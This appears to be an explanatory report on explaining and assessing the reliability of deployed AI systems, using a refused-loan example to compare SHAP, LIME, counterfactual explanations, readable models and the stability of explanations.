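# Explaining deployed AI systems to users and regulators, and assessing how reliable they are in practice

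## What does it mean to explain an AI system that is already in use?

An AI system is in use once people outside the team that built it depend on it, as when a bank scores loan applications with it, a hospital sorts scans with it, or a phone company's customers type their complaints into it. Explaining such a system means giving those people a true account, in terms they can use, of why it produces the outputs it does. Assessing its reliability means finding out how consistently it does its job and how much damage its failures cause. The firm that builds or supplies the system is the provider, and the firm that uses it in its own work is the deployer. These are often different firms, in which case the deployer has to account for a system it did not build.

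### One refused loan

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan of €15,000. A scoring model that the bank bought from an outside provider estimates her chance of default at 29 per cent. The bank lends only when that chance is below 10 per cent, so the loan officer turns her down. At least five parties may now want an explanation, and no single explanation will suit them all.

The loan officer has a number on a screen and a customer across the desk. What matters there is whether to believe this score for this customer: what drove it, whether something in the file looks wrong, whether the case is too unusual for the model. The applicant is the affected person, the one the decision is about. She wants to know if the bank had her facts right, what she could change before applying again, and how to object. (What the law entitles her to is a separate matter.)

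The bank also has an overseer, who watches the system at work and can step in. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), where XAI means explainable AI, distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves every output before it takes effect, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can stop it. A single refusal means little to a person on the loop, but if refusals of self-employed applicants double within a week, the overseer has to find out whether the applicants changed or the system broke.

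The model validator works for the bank but independently of the model's developers. Validation is part of model risk management, the procedures a firm uses to test, document and monitor the models it relies on. A validator wants to know how the model behaves across all applicants, what assumptions are built into it and when it stops working. The supervisory authority is a public body that checks whether firms follow the rules. It wants evidence that the bank understands the model well enough to take responsibility for it, and that the refusals do not hide unlawful discrimination.

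For a long time, explanations went mostly to the people who built the models. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study, found that engineers and data scientists used explanation methods to check models before release, and that firms seldom showed the results to end users. According to *Information That Matters* (2024), the explanations available five years later still rarely met the needs of affected people. Deployment also involves people nobody considered during development. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists managers who must justify outputs to clients, and auditors who want rigorous documentation.

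One explanation cannot serve everybody, because adding detail tends to make it less clear. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compare the problem to a neuroscience professor who describes a finding differently to a colleague, an undergraduate and family. The short version leaves out things that are true. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Human-in-the-loop AI*, draw on a British-French research project to reach a similar view, that explainability is a process that depends on context, users and purpose, not a single technical feature.

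### Explainability and interpretability

The field's terminology is inconsistent, and the inconsistency matters for two terms, explainability and interpretability. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, ties explainability to why a model produced an output, and interpretability to how its inner workings produced it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards body NIST, reverses the two: explainability concerns how, and interpretability concerns why, including what the output means to the user. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the conflict in a footnote. Many researchers avoid it by treating the words as synonyms.

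So a bank that promises an "interpretable" model has promised one thing to a reader of the institute's paper and something else to a reader of NIST's. The wording may yet move, since NIST (2026) has put a draft successor to its framework out for comment. (The draft's title speaks of "super intelligence", which US agencies now write where they used to write "artificial intelligence", as OCC (2026), a framework from a US bank supervisor, notes.)

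From here on, this report uses the institute's definitions of the two terms. *Explainability* is the extent to which a person can be told why a system produced a given output. *Interpretability* is the extent to which a person can understand how the system works internally to reach its outputs. By these definitions, an interpretable model is also explainable, and a model too complicated to understand internally may still be partly explainable. Both are matters of degree, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that a supervisor's verdict on a model will quite often be "yes, to a certain extent".

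### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

Suppose first that the bank's model is a logistic regression, an old and simple statistical method. It adds up a score *s* from the facts in the file:

*s* = −4 + 3 × (debt as a share of yearly income) + 0.8 × (payments missed in the past year)

and converts the score into a probability of default, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). The applicant owes half a year's income and missed two payments. Her score is −4 + 1.5 + 1.6 = −0.9, which gives the 29 per cent.

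The formula with its weights is a *global* explanation because it describes how the model treats every applicant. Her own sum is a *local* explanation because it accounts for one output. Debt added 1.5 to her score and missed payments added 1.6. The sum also shows that with no missed payments her score would have been −2.5 and her probability about 8 per cent, low enough for the loan. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that developers, validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, while customers mostly need local ones.

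Phillips and colleagues call models like this self-interpretable, meaning that the model is its own explanation. Short decision trees, which sort cases through a chain of if-then questions, are also self-interpretable. A deep neural network is not, because it may have billions of weights that interact in ways nobody can follow by reading them. Such a model needs a *post hoc* explanation, which separate software computes after the fact, often by feeding the model altered inputs and recording the outputs. Some methods assign each input a number for its contribution (feature attribution), while others look for a change to the input that would have changed the outcome (counterfactual explanation).

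The usual reason for lending money with a model that nobody can read is accuracy, but Phillips and colleagues report a dispute over whether readable models are less accurate. According to several sources they are, while the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that in many cases they are just as accurate.

The label "readable by design" also deserves some suspicion. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can hold only about seven rules in mind, so a decision tree with four thousand branches isn't readable in practice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language-processing models, treats "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs testing. Its example is attention, which gives each word of the input a weight. Researchers had taken those weights to show how the model reasons, until later experiments cast doubt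 on that interpretation.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the bank's model is a neural network, and post hoc software produces the explanation "refused because of two missed payments". This is plausible, since the bank officer, the applicant and a judge would all accept it. It is *faithful* only if the missed payments actually determined the score. If the applicant's postcode determined the score instead, the explanation would be just as plausible but false.

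Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes the explanation shows the model's actual reasoning. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst possible outcome. This seems right, because a judge with no explanation would at least know that something was missing.

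Asking people whether an explanation seems right cannot establish that it is accurate, since anyone who could judge that would already understand the model. Showing that an explanation helps people do better work does not establish its accuracy either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional program that highlights words in a text to "explain" a model's answer. The program highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their results improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model did.

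An explanation simpler than the model cannot be faithful in every respect, because simplifying loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for measuring how faithful an explanation is for a particular task or type of input, rather than labeling it faithful or unfaithful. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with researchers using indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and reach conclusions that can vary by task and model.

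An explanation can also be faithful when the decision was wrong, and Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision it explains. A faithful explanation of a bad decision is very useful because it would reveal the role of the postcode.

### Why a deployed system is more than a model

The model was only one part of the system that refused the loan. A credit bureau sent a record of missed payments, software turned the record into inputs, the bank set its limit at 10 per cent, a screen displayed the result in red, and an officer decided not to challenge it. A fault at any of these steps could have caused the refusal. If the bureau had confused the applicant with someone of the same name, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model would include that error, which would help her only if she saw the explanation.

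European law also distinguishes models from systems. A recital of the EU's AI Act, in the online collection *AI Act Documents*, states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission similarly reasons that AI agents, programs that take actions as well as produce text, will typically count as systems because they usually have some form of interface. The distinction matters because, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out, rules of this kind are meant to give model providers and system providers different obligations.

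An AI system can fail because of the infrastructure around its model. In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the decline to three infrastructure bugs. As The Decoder summarised the findings, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Studying the model's inner workings would not have revealed the misrouted requests. Internal checks did not catch the problems right away, and the first reports looked like ordinary complaints, so Anthropic investigated only after their number grew.

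Deployed systems also change. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that some models update automatically as new data arrive, and that existing rules don't make clear what counts as a change to an AI model. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because the software picks each word partly at random. The deployer may know little about any of this. The same paper cites a survey by two UK authorities in which half the respondents only partially understood the AI technologies they used, because the models came from third parties.

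What a system is allowed to do can matter more than how sophisticated its model is. In an example the OCC gives bank examiners, a simple rule-following agent authorized to start payments could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

### The vocabulary of reliability

*Robustness* is how little a model's output changes or worsens when inputs or conditions change in ways that should not matter. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent, which should do the same thing for "cancel my subscription" as for "end my plan". *Stability of an explanation* is the same idea applied to the explanation. If the applicant corrects her income by €10 and is still refused, the main reason in the letter should not change from missed payments to length of employment.

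*Calibration* is agreement between a system's stated confidence and its actual success rate. If a weather service is well calibrated, it rains on about 80 per cent of the days for which the service gives an 80 per cent chance of rain. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use, as when someone in Brazil uses a bird-identification app built on European photographs. A good app would warn the user that it might not identify Brazilian birds correctly. Phillips and colleagues want systems to recognise such limits, and their bird classifier reports that it found no bird when it is given a picture of an apple.

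*Reliability* is the broadest of these terms. NIST borrows a standard engineering definition, the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. After surveying practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures kill people, Rabanser and colleagues describe a reliable system as one that performs its task consistently, withstands disturbance, fails predictably and keeps the harm of its failures small. An average success rate does not show most of this. For example, two dictation programs might each get 95 per cent of words right, but one makes mistakes only with surnames, which a typist soon learns to check, while the other drops words at random, occasionally including "not".

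### Explained but unreliable, reliable but unexplained

A system can be explainable or reliable without being both, as two more invented cases show. In the first, the bank uses the logistic regression above, which everyone concerned can read. The credit bureau then changes its feed so that "missed payments" covers five years instead of one. The formula hasn't changed, and every refusal still comes with an exact and faithful explanation, but the estimates are now too high for thousands of people. An alert applicant might notice the error from her explanation ("but I missed those payments four years ago"), which is a good reason to give it to her, but the explanation did not keep the system working.

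In the second case, a postal service sorts letters with a neural network that reads handwritten postcodes. Staff check a large random sample every month, the error rate stays very low, and the network passes illegible envelopes to a person. Nobody can say why it read a particular squiggle as a 7, but nobody minds much, because a mistake only delays a letter by a day. The same record of accuracy would not satisfy someone who was refused a loan and needs to know the reason to contest the decision.

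According to NIST, a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, and an accurate system may be opaque. NIST adds that it is hard to determine whether an opaque system has qualities such as accuracy, and to keep doing so as the system evolves. The postal service knows its network is reliable only because staff keep checking the envelopes, and last month's sample is weak evidence of how the network will handle a new style of handwriting.

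## How is a single decision explained, and what does each method leave out?

Someone who is denied a loan needs a reason for that decision, even if the lender's overall record is good. The main post hoc explanation methods give different kinds of reasons, and what each leaves out is easiest to see on a model small enough to check by hand.

Suppose a bank scores applicants on two facts, yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of euros:

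score = −1 + 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt

The bank subtracts another 0.3 if income is under 35 and debt is over 10, and it approves everyone who scores 0 or more. One applicant earns 30 and owes 12. Her score is −1 + 1.5 − 1.2 − 0.3 = −1.0, so she gets no loan.

The penalty of 0.3 makes this harder to explain than a plain sum. It can't be assigned to her income or her debt alone, because it applies only when the two occur together. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees contain many such interactions, and any explanation has to handle them in some way.

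### Shapley values (SHAP)

The best-known form of feature attribution is SHAP, among the techniques that UK financial firms use most, according to a survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on a result from game theory about how to divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and a reference case's score.

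The reference is an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 8, who scores 0.2. The gap between this score and the refused applicant's is −1.2. To divide the gap among the inputs, the software changes the reference applicant's values to the refused applicant's, one input at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step.

- If income changes first, the score falls from 0.2 to −0.3, a step of −0.5. Changing the debt then takes it to −1.0, a step of −0.7.
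- If debt changes first, the score falls from 0.2 to −0.2, a step of −0.4. Changing the income then takes it to −1.0, a step of −0.8.

Whichever input changes second sets off the penalty, so the order matters. SHAP takes the average over all orders. Income gets (−0.5 − 0.8) / 2 = −0.65 and debt gets (−0.4 − 0.7) / 2 = −0.55, which add up to −1.2. For *n* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

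The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so the software usually estimates the sum.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula has three properties at once. The contributions add up to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never shrinks when the model changes so as to depend on it more. This is a strong argument for the formula, but the proof takes for granted a way of filling in the "absent" inputs, and somebody has to choose one. The choice makes a large difference to the refused applicant:

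| Reference (income, debt) | Reference score | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 8 | 0.2 | −0.65 | −0.55 |
| 30, 4 | 0.1 | 0 | −1.1 |
| 50, 12 | 0.3 | −1.3 | 0 |

All three rows are correct. The second compares the applicant with someone who earns the same, so her income can't account for any of the difference. The third compares her with someone who owes the same, so her debt can't. The bank's choice of reference therefore determines the reason it gives, and a customer who sees only "debt: −1.1" cannot tell that the bank made that choice. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a sample explanation for insurers, in which driving history had a 40 per cent impact on a customer's premium, vehicle type 30 per cent and location 20 per cent. In the same style, the bank could truthfully tell this applicant that her income had an impact of 54 per cent, 100 per cent or none, depending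 on the reference it used.

Most software compares the applicant with an average over many past applicants instead of with a single one. That makes the choice of comparison less arbitrary, though someone still has to decide whether the group includes everyone who applied or only those who got loans. Lundberg and Lee's definition fills in absent inputs with values that fit the known ones. The usual shortcut treats inputs as independent, so it can score people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

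The values −0.65 and −0.55 also don't show the 0.3 penalty separately. Each includes half of it, so the applicant can't tell from them that escaping either condition would remove the whole penalty. She also can't tell how far she is from approval.

### Local approximation (LIME)

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took another route with LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Their idea is that even a very complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. The software goes through four steps:

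1. It invents a few thousand applicants by altering the real one's details.
2. It runs the bank's model on each of them and records the scores.
3. It gives each invented applicant a weight that shrinks with distance *D* from the real one, for instance exp(−*D*² / σ²), where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. It fits a simple model to those scores, usually a linear one with few inputs, so that the heavily weighted cases count most.

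The slopes of the fitted model are the explanation. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' demonstrations, a program sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones and got 94 per cent right on held-out data. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. This problem could not be seen from the accuracy figure alone.

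σ sets the size of the neighbourhood, but nothing in the method determines how large it should be. We can see the effect of this choice by keeping the applicant's income at 30, sampling debts evenly around 12, and fitting a straight line. To keep the sums short, we use a sharp cut-off instead of gradual weights. With debts from 11 to 13, the slope is −0.10 per thousand euros, as in the bank's formula. The penalty applies to everyone in that sample, so it is absorbed into the constant and the explanation doesn't show it. With debts from 8 to 16, some of the invented applicants owe less than 10 and avoid the penalty, and the resulting jump steepens the slope to −0.142. With debts from 0 to 24, the jump has less effect and the slope is −0.118. Debt can therefore appear up to 42 per cent more important than it does with the narrowest range, depending on a setting that the applicant will never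 hear about.

For tables of data, the standard LIME software cuts each input into ranges, four by default, and reports the effect of being in a range ("debt between 10 and 15") instead of a slope. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out mathematically what this version computes when it draws many samples. They showed that the explanation of a linear model is proportional to the model's true coefficients, and that LIME ignores inputs the model does not use. But they also showed that an input's coefficient in the explanation can cancel to zero at certain neighbourhood sizes, and that LIME creates artefacts that may mislead when the model is made of decision trees. An earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), concluded that users should not attach much importance to the sizes of the coefficients.

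Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no faithful linear explanation may exist where a model bends sharply even close to the case in question. They proposed measuring how well the simple model fits its sample and showing that figure to the user. This would help, although a good fit in one neighbourhood still reveals nothing about the next. (LIME and SHAP can also disagree with each other, or change their answer when the input barely changes, which is a separate problem.)

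### Counterfactual explanations

The applicant may care more about what would have got her the loan than about shares and slopes. With a debt of 12, an income of 44 would have been enough, since −1 + 2.2 − 1.2 = 0. With an income of 30, a debt of 5 would have been enough. These are counterfactual explanations, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* with European data protection law in mind. Their version gives different values for some inputs and states the score the model would have returned if everything else had stayed the same.

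To find one, the software searches for an altered case *x*′ that makes

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − target)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

as small as possible, where *f* is the model and *d* measures the distance from the real case *x*. The search repeats with larger and larger λ until the score is close enough to the target. Much the same search produces adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model err.

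There is almost always more than one change that would reverse a decision. The loan model approves anyone whose income is at least 20 plus twice their debt, both in thousands of euros, so the applicant could qualify with an income of 34 and a debt of 7, an income of 36 and a debt of 8, or many other combinations. Which one is closest to the applicant's current position depends on how the software measures distance. If it adds up the changes in euros, paying off 7,000 is closer than earning 14,000 more. If it uses straight-line distance, the nearest point is an income of 32.8 with a debt of 6.4.

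Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by how much that input typically varies among people. Suppose incomes in the bank's files typically lie 10 from the middle value and debts 4. The rise in income then counts as 14 / 10 = 1.4 and the fall in debt as 7 / 4 = 1.75, so the bank would advise her to earn more. Wachter and colleagues compared distance measures on a small neural network they had trained to predict law students' first-year grades from race, college grades and an entrance exam. They looked for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. With plain straight-line distance, the software proposed races of 0.3 and −0.3, though the data allowed only 0 and 1. When they restricted race to valid values, it proposed a college grade average of 8.4 for one student who had 2.7. With the recommended distance, the proposals were sensible and changed only the exam score,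 except that for the black students they also changed race to white.

That last result showed that the network depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Similarly, "a debt of 5 would have brought approval" leaves out income, even though the applicant's low income counted against her.

A close counterfactual may not be feasible. Someone might be able to clear 7,000 of debt within a year but have no prospect of a 47 per cent pay rise, and a distance formula doesn't reflect that difference unless somebody builds it in. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several varied counterfactuals and taking account of which facts a person can change.

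A counterfactual also doesn't show what a change would cause outside the model. The formula changes one input and holds the others fixed, but in practice inputs often change together. If she takes a better job in another town and borrows 3,000 for a car to get there, her income will be 44 and her debt 15, which gives a score of −0.3 and another refusal. If she instead clears the debt with a loan from her brother that no credit bureau records, her score will rise to the approval line, but she will be no better able to repay. The counterfactual describes the model correctly in both cases.

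Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. They thought accurate ones were extremely hard to build and explain to lay people, and unnecessary for a use they had in mind, checking for mistakes. The method works very well for that purpose. If the applicant really owes 4 but the bank has recorded 12, she can see from "a debt of 5 would have brought approval" that the error led to her rejection. Its value as advice about the future depends on assumptions about her life and on the bank keeping the same model until she reapplies.

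### What can anyone conclude from a local explanation?

SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals each describe one decision, but people tend to draw conclusions about other cases from them. An applicant who hears that an income of 44 would have been enough will assume that 45 would have been too. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) asked when such inferences are justified.

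They start from the set of all models that the recipient considers possible. Learning the decision eliminates some of them, and learning the explanation may eliminate more. They call an explanation *informative* if, for some random sample of other cases, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions than were possible before the explanation. Otherwise, every pattern of predictions for those cases that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it.

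By this definition, the common methods fail whenever the possible models are complicated enough. In the loan example, SHAP's shares of −0.65 and −0.55 came from just four scores, those of the applicant, the reference applicant and the two hybrids between them. A different model could give any score to someone who earns 31 and owes 11 and still produce the same shares. Averaging over the whole population does not help if the model may be a decision tree of any depth, because a deep enough tree can put other people into boxes so small that they barely affect the averages, and can compensate for any change that remains. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP is uninformative for such trees, and even for sums of such trees that each use a single input. The slope of the score at one point, which is roughly what LIME estimates, is uninformative for smooth models whose slope may change arbitrarily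 fast.

For counterfactuals, the result depends on whether the altered case really is the closest one. If it is, everyone closer to the applicant than that point also gets a refusal, which is real information. Practical software uses a search that cannot guarantee this, and without the guarantee she learns about one imaginary person only. A related method, anchors, gives a rule that covers the case, such as "income under 35 and debt over 10: refused". Anchors are informative for trees of any depth only if the rule has no exceptions. (This one has none, as it happens, since the highest score available under those conditions is below −0.5.)

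The problem remains even if the bank is honest, the explanations are computed exactly, and the recipient collects any finite number of them. Knowing that the model is simple does help. SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows that the tree has limited depth, and slopes become informative if there is a known limit on how fast they can change.

The proofs concern what a recipient can rule out with certainty, and the set of all decision trees includes ones no bank would train. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future work, and they note that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or debugging code. Their result covers only tabular data, not language models. Still, the practical lesson seems sound that what an applicant can infer from an explanation depends on how simple the model is, and the explanation doesn't include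 that information. A bank could supply it. If it told her that a higher income never lowers anyone's score, she could safely conclude that 45 would do as well as 44.

### Models readable by design

If explanations are trustworthy mainly when the model is simple, the bank might as well use a simple model and show it to people. Multiplying the loan formula by 20 turns it into a scorecard. An applicant gets one point for each thousand of income, loses two for each thousand of debt, loses six more if income is under 35 thousand and debt is over 10 thousand, and needs 20 points for approval. The refused applicant has 30 − 24 − 6 = 0 points. The scorecard shows everything the other methods left out, including the penalty and the distance to approval.

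Scorecards are the simplest members of a larger family of models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) classes them as a kind of linear model, and linear models as a kind of additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. A reader can inspect the curves one at a time. The explainable boosting machine, a popular modern version, builds its curves from many small decision trees. It can also include a few terms for pairs of inputs, which it would need to represent the penalty. A single decision tree is readable if it is small, but one that splits on one input at a time would suit this bank badly. The bank's approval line runs diagonally, so the tree would need many splits to approximate it in small steps.

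Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the best-known case for using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. One of its arguments is that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong for a tenth of cases, nobody knows which tenth. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the program of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. The linear model could approximate the scores and still be wrong about how COMPAS computed them.

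COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person, so if clerks mistype one in a hundred, over half of all files contain an error. It also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Three if-then rules about age and past offences predicted re-arrest as well as COMPAS did, and anyone can check them by hand.

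The main question about readable models is whether they predict less accurately. Rudin calls it a myth that they must, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns, and reports never having met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. Some recent results support this view. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine reached 0.8430 (1 is perfect), against 0.8439 for CatBoost, a leading method that combines many trees, and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large pretrained network. It also scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took about 19 minutes. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues also dispute a strict trade-off between accuracy and readability in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2026).

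Broader comparisons do find a gap. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, tested 16 kinds of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets. They measured how far each model's error could still fall, on average, if one switched to whichever method did best on that dataset:

| Model, tuned and combined with variants of itself | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network, top of the ranking) | 6.4% |
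| CatBoost (many trees) | 7.6% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 14.4% |
| Random forest (many trees) | 14.9% |
| Linear model | 30.6% |

A reduction of 14.4 per cent would lower an error of 0.200 to 0.171, which is enough to matter to a bank with a million customers. The ratings imply that RealMLP would beat the explainable boosting machine on about five datasets in six. But the explainable boosting machine, a readable model, slightly outperformed unreadable random forests and was far ahead of the linear model. The claim that readable models are less accurate is therefore much truer of older models than of newer ones.

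Averages also hide differences between datasets. In *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network designed to be readable matched XGBoost, another leading method that combines many trees, on two datasets and did slightly worse on three others. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which black boxes won by a limited margin. In lending, according to *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025), tree ensembles became popular because they predicted better than logistic regression.

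Rudin objects that such benchmarks hold the data fixed. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on any fixed dataset. The larger gains came when the team could read a model, notice something wrong in the data and correct it. Garreau and von Luxburg give an example of what a team might notice. A model of pneumonia deaths rated patients with asthma as *less* at risk, probably because hospitals had treated them faster. TabArena does not measure the gains from correcting data, because Erickson and colleagues tested every model without reworking the inputs. Their results are therefore largely compatible with Rudin's claim, since a black box may well perform best on a given dataset even though a readable model may help a team improve the data.

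Each bank has to measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model. There is also no reliable rule for which readable model to try first. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. It found a clear ranking for predicting a quantity, with explainable boosting machines near the top. For sorting cases into two classes, such as people who will repay and people who won't, it found no stable ranking, and nothing it measured about a dataset reliably predicted which method would do best.

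## Can an explanation be trusted if a small change alters it?

A bank that chooses a black-box model has to rely on post hoc explanations, which may be quite different for two almost identical customers. This difference doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong. The explanation software may be erratic, or the model may really treat the two customers differently. The bank needs to know which before it can decide what to fix.

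### Measuring stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a way to put a number on stability. If *e*(*x*) is the explanation of an input *x*, such as its list of attributions, the measure is the largest value of

‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖

over all inputs *x*′ within a small chosen distance of *x*. The double bars stand for the size of a difference. A result of 5 means that somewhere nearby, a change of 0.01 in the input changes the explanation by 0.05. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola name no ideal value and use the measure only to compare methods. (Units matter too, since measuring income in euros instead of thousands makes the ratio a thousand times smaller.)

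They want stability because an explanation meant to hold around a point should stay roughly the same near that point. LIME and SHAP met this standard on a simple linear classifier. On a small neural network, both gave explanations that varied considerably between nearby points and often contradicted each other. In another test, an image classifier gave two photographs that look the same to a person almost identical probabilities of showing a bull mastiff, 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the explanations were very different.

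### Why explanations of image models proved fragile

Explanations of image classifiers are often saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels that mattered most. The simplest kind shows the gradient, the slope of the classifier's score with respect to each pixel. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested three popular methods on 512 photographs that a network had labelled correctly. They randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. Deliberately chosen changes had a much larger effect. They worried about doctors using such maps to decide where to take a biopsy.

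Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, found that changes too small for people to notice could give a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat. They got similar results with six explanation methods, while the network's outputs typically changed by about a thousandth.

A small change to an image can leave a neural network's score unchanged and still turn the gradient. The geometry is similar to that of a hiking map, where the steepest way down is always at right angles to the contour line. A walker who follows a contour around the sharp corner of a ridge stays at the same height, but within a few steps the steepest way down swings from east to south. A network's score resembles a landscape with many sharp corners and thousands of directions instead of two. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a smooth network, the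 direction of the gradient changes by at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface of equal output. That distance can be much longer than the straight line between the original image and the changed one.

The number of inputs also matters, because tiny changes to many pixels add up. In the simplest network that Ghorbani and colleagues analysed, the possible effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs if all the weights are equal. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is a factor of about 390.

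*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) gives a different limit on how much an explanation can change for a given change in input. The limit is the model's sensitivity to its input multiplied by the explanation's sensitivity to the model's output. Some models reach it exactly, so it can't be tightened for all cases. It doesn't offer much reassurance for images like the dog, though, because the second factor must be very large if the output barely changes while the map changes completely.

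Ghorbani and colleagues attributed the difference between the explanations to the fragility of the network rather than to a flaw in the methods. A gradient map correctly shows the slope at both the original image and the altered one.

### A jump in the model or noise in the software

The same thing can happen in the loan model. Two applicants each owe 12 (in thousands of euros, as before). One earns 34.9, just under the limit of 35, and so incurs the penalty of 0.3. The other earns 35.1 and escapes it. Compared with the reference applicant who earns 40 and owes 8, their SHAP values are:

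| Income | Score | Income's share | Debt's share | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34.9 | −0.755 | −0.405 | −0.55 | refused |
| 35.1 | −0.445 | −0.245 | −0.40 | refused |

The ratio of change in explanation to change in input is about 1.1, against 0.05 for applicants who earn 36 and 36.2. The ratio grows without limit as incomes on either side of 35 get closer together, and it reaches about 106 when they are two euros apart. Both explanations are still faithful, and each adds up exactly to the gap between that applicant's score and the reference score. They differ because the model's score jumps at 35. If the bank dislikes the result, it should reconsider the abrupt penalty, because a steadier explanation would only hide the jump.

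The gradient, by contrast, is stable because it does not reflect the penalty at all. It is 0.05 per thousand of income and −0.10 per thousand of debt on both sides of the line.

Random sampling in the explanation software can also change an explanation, even when the applicant and the model stay the same. When a model has many inputs, SHAP software often tries only a random sample of the possible orders of those inputs. For the applicant who earns 30 and owes 12, the exact shares rank income slightly above debt (−0.65 against −0.55). If the software drew ten orders at random, about one run in six would rank debt above income. With a hundred orders, fewer than one run in 2,000 would.

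More computation removes this kind of instability, and the bank can detect it by explaining the same case twice. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) applies significance tests to attributions to separate real differences from noise. Some methods are also unstable because of how they are designed. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) found that most methods it tested were not robust even when the model they explained was. LIME, which explains an image through a few patches, did especially badly in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's tests on handwritten digits.

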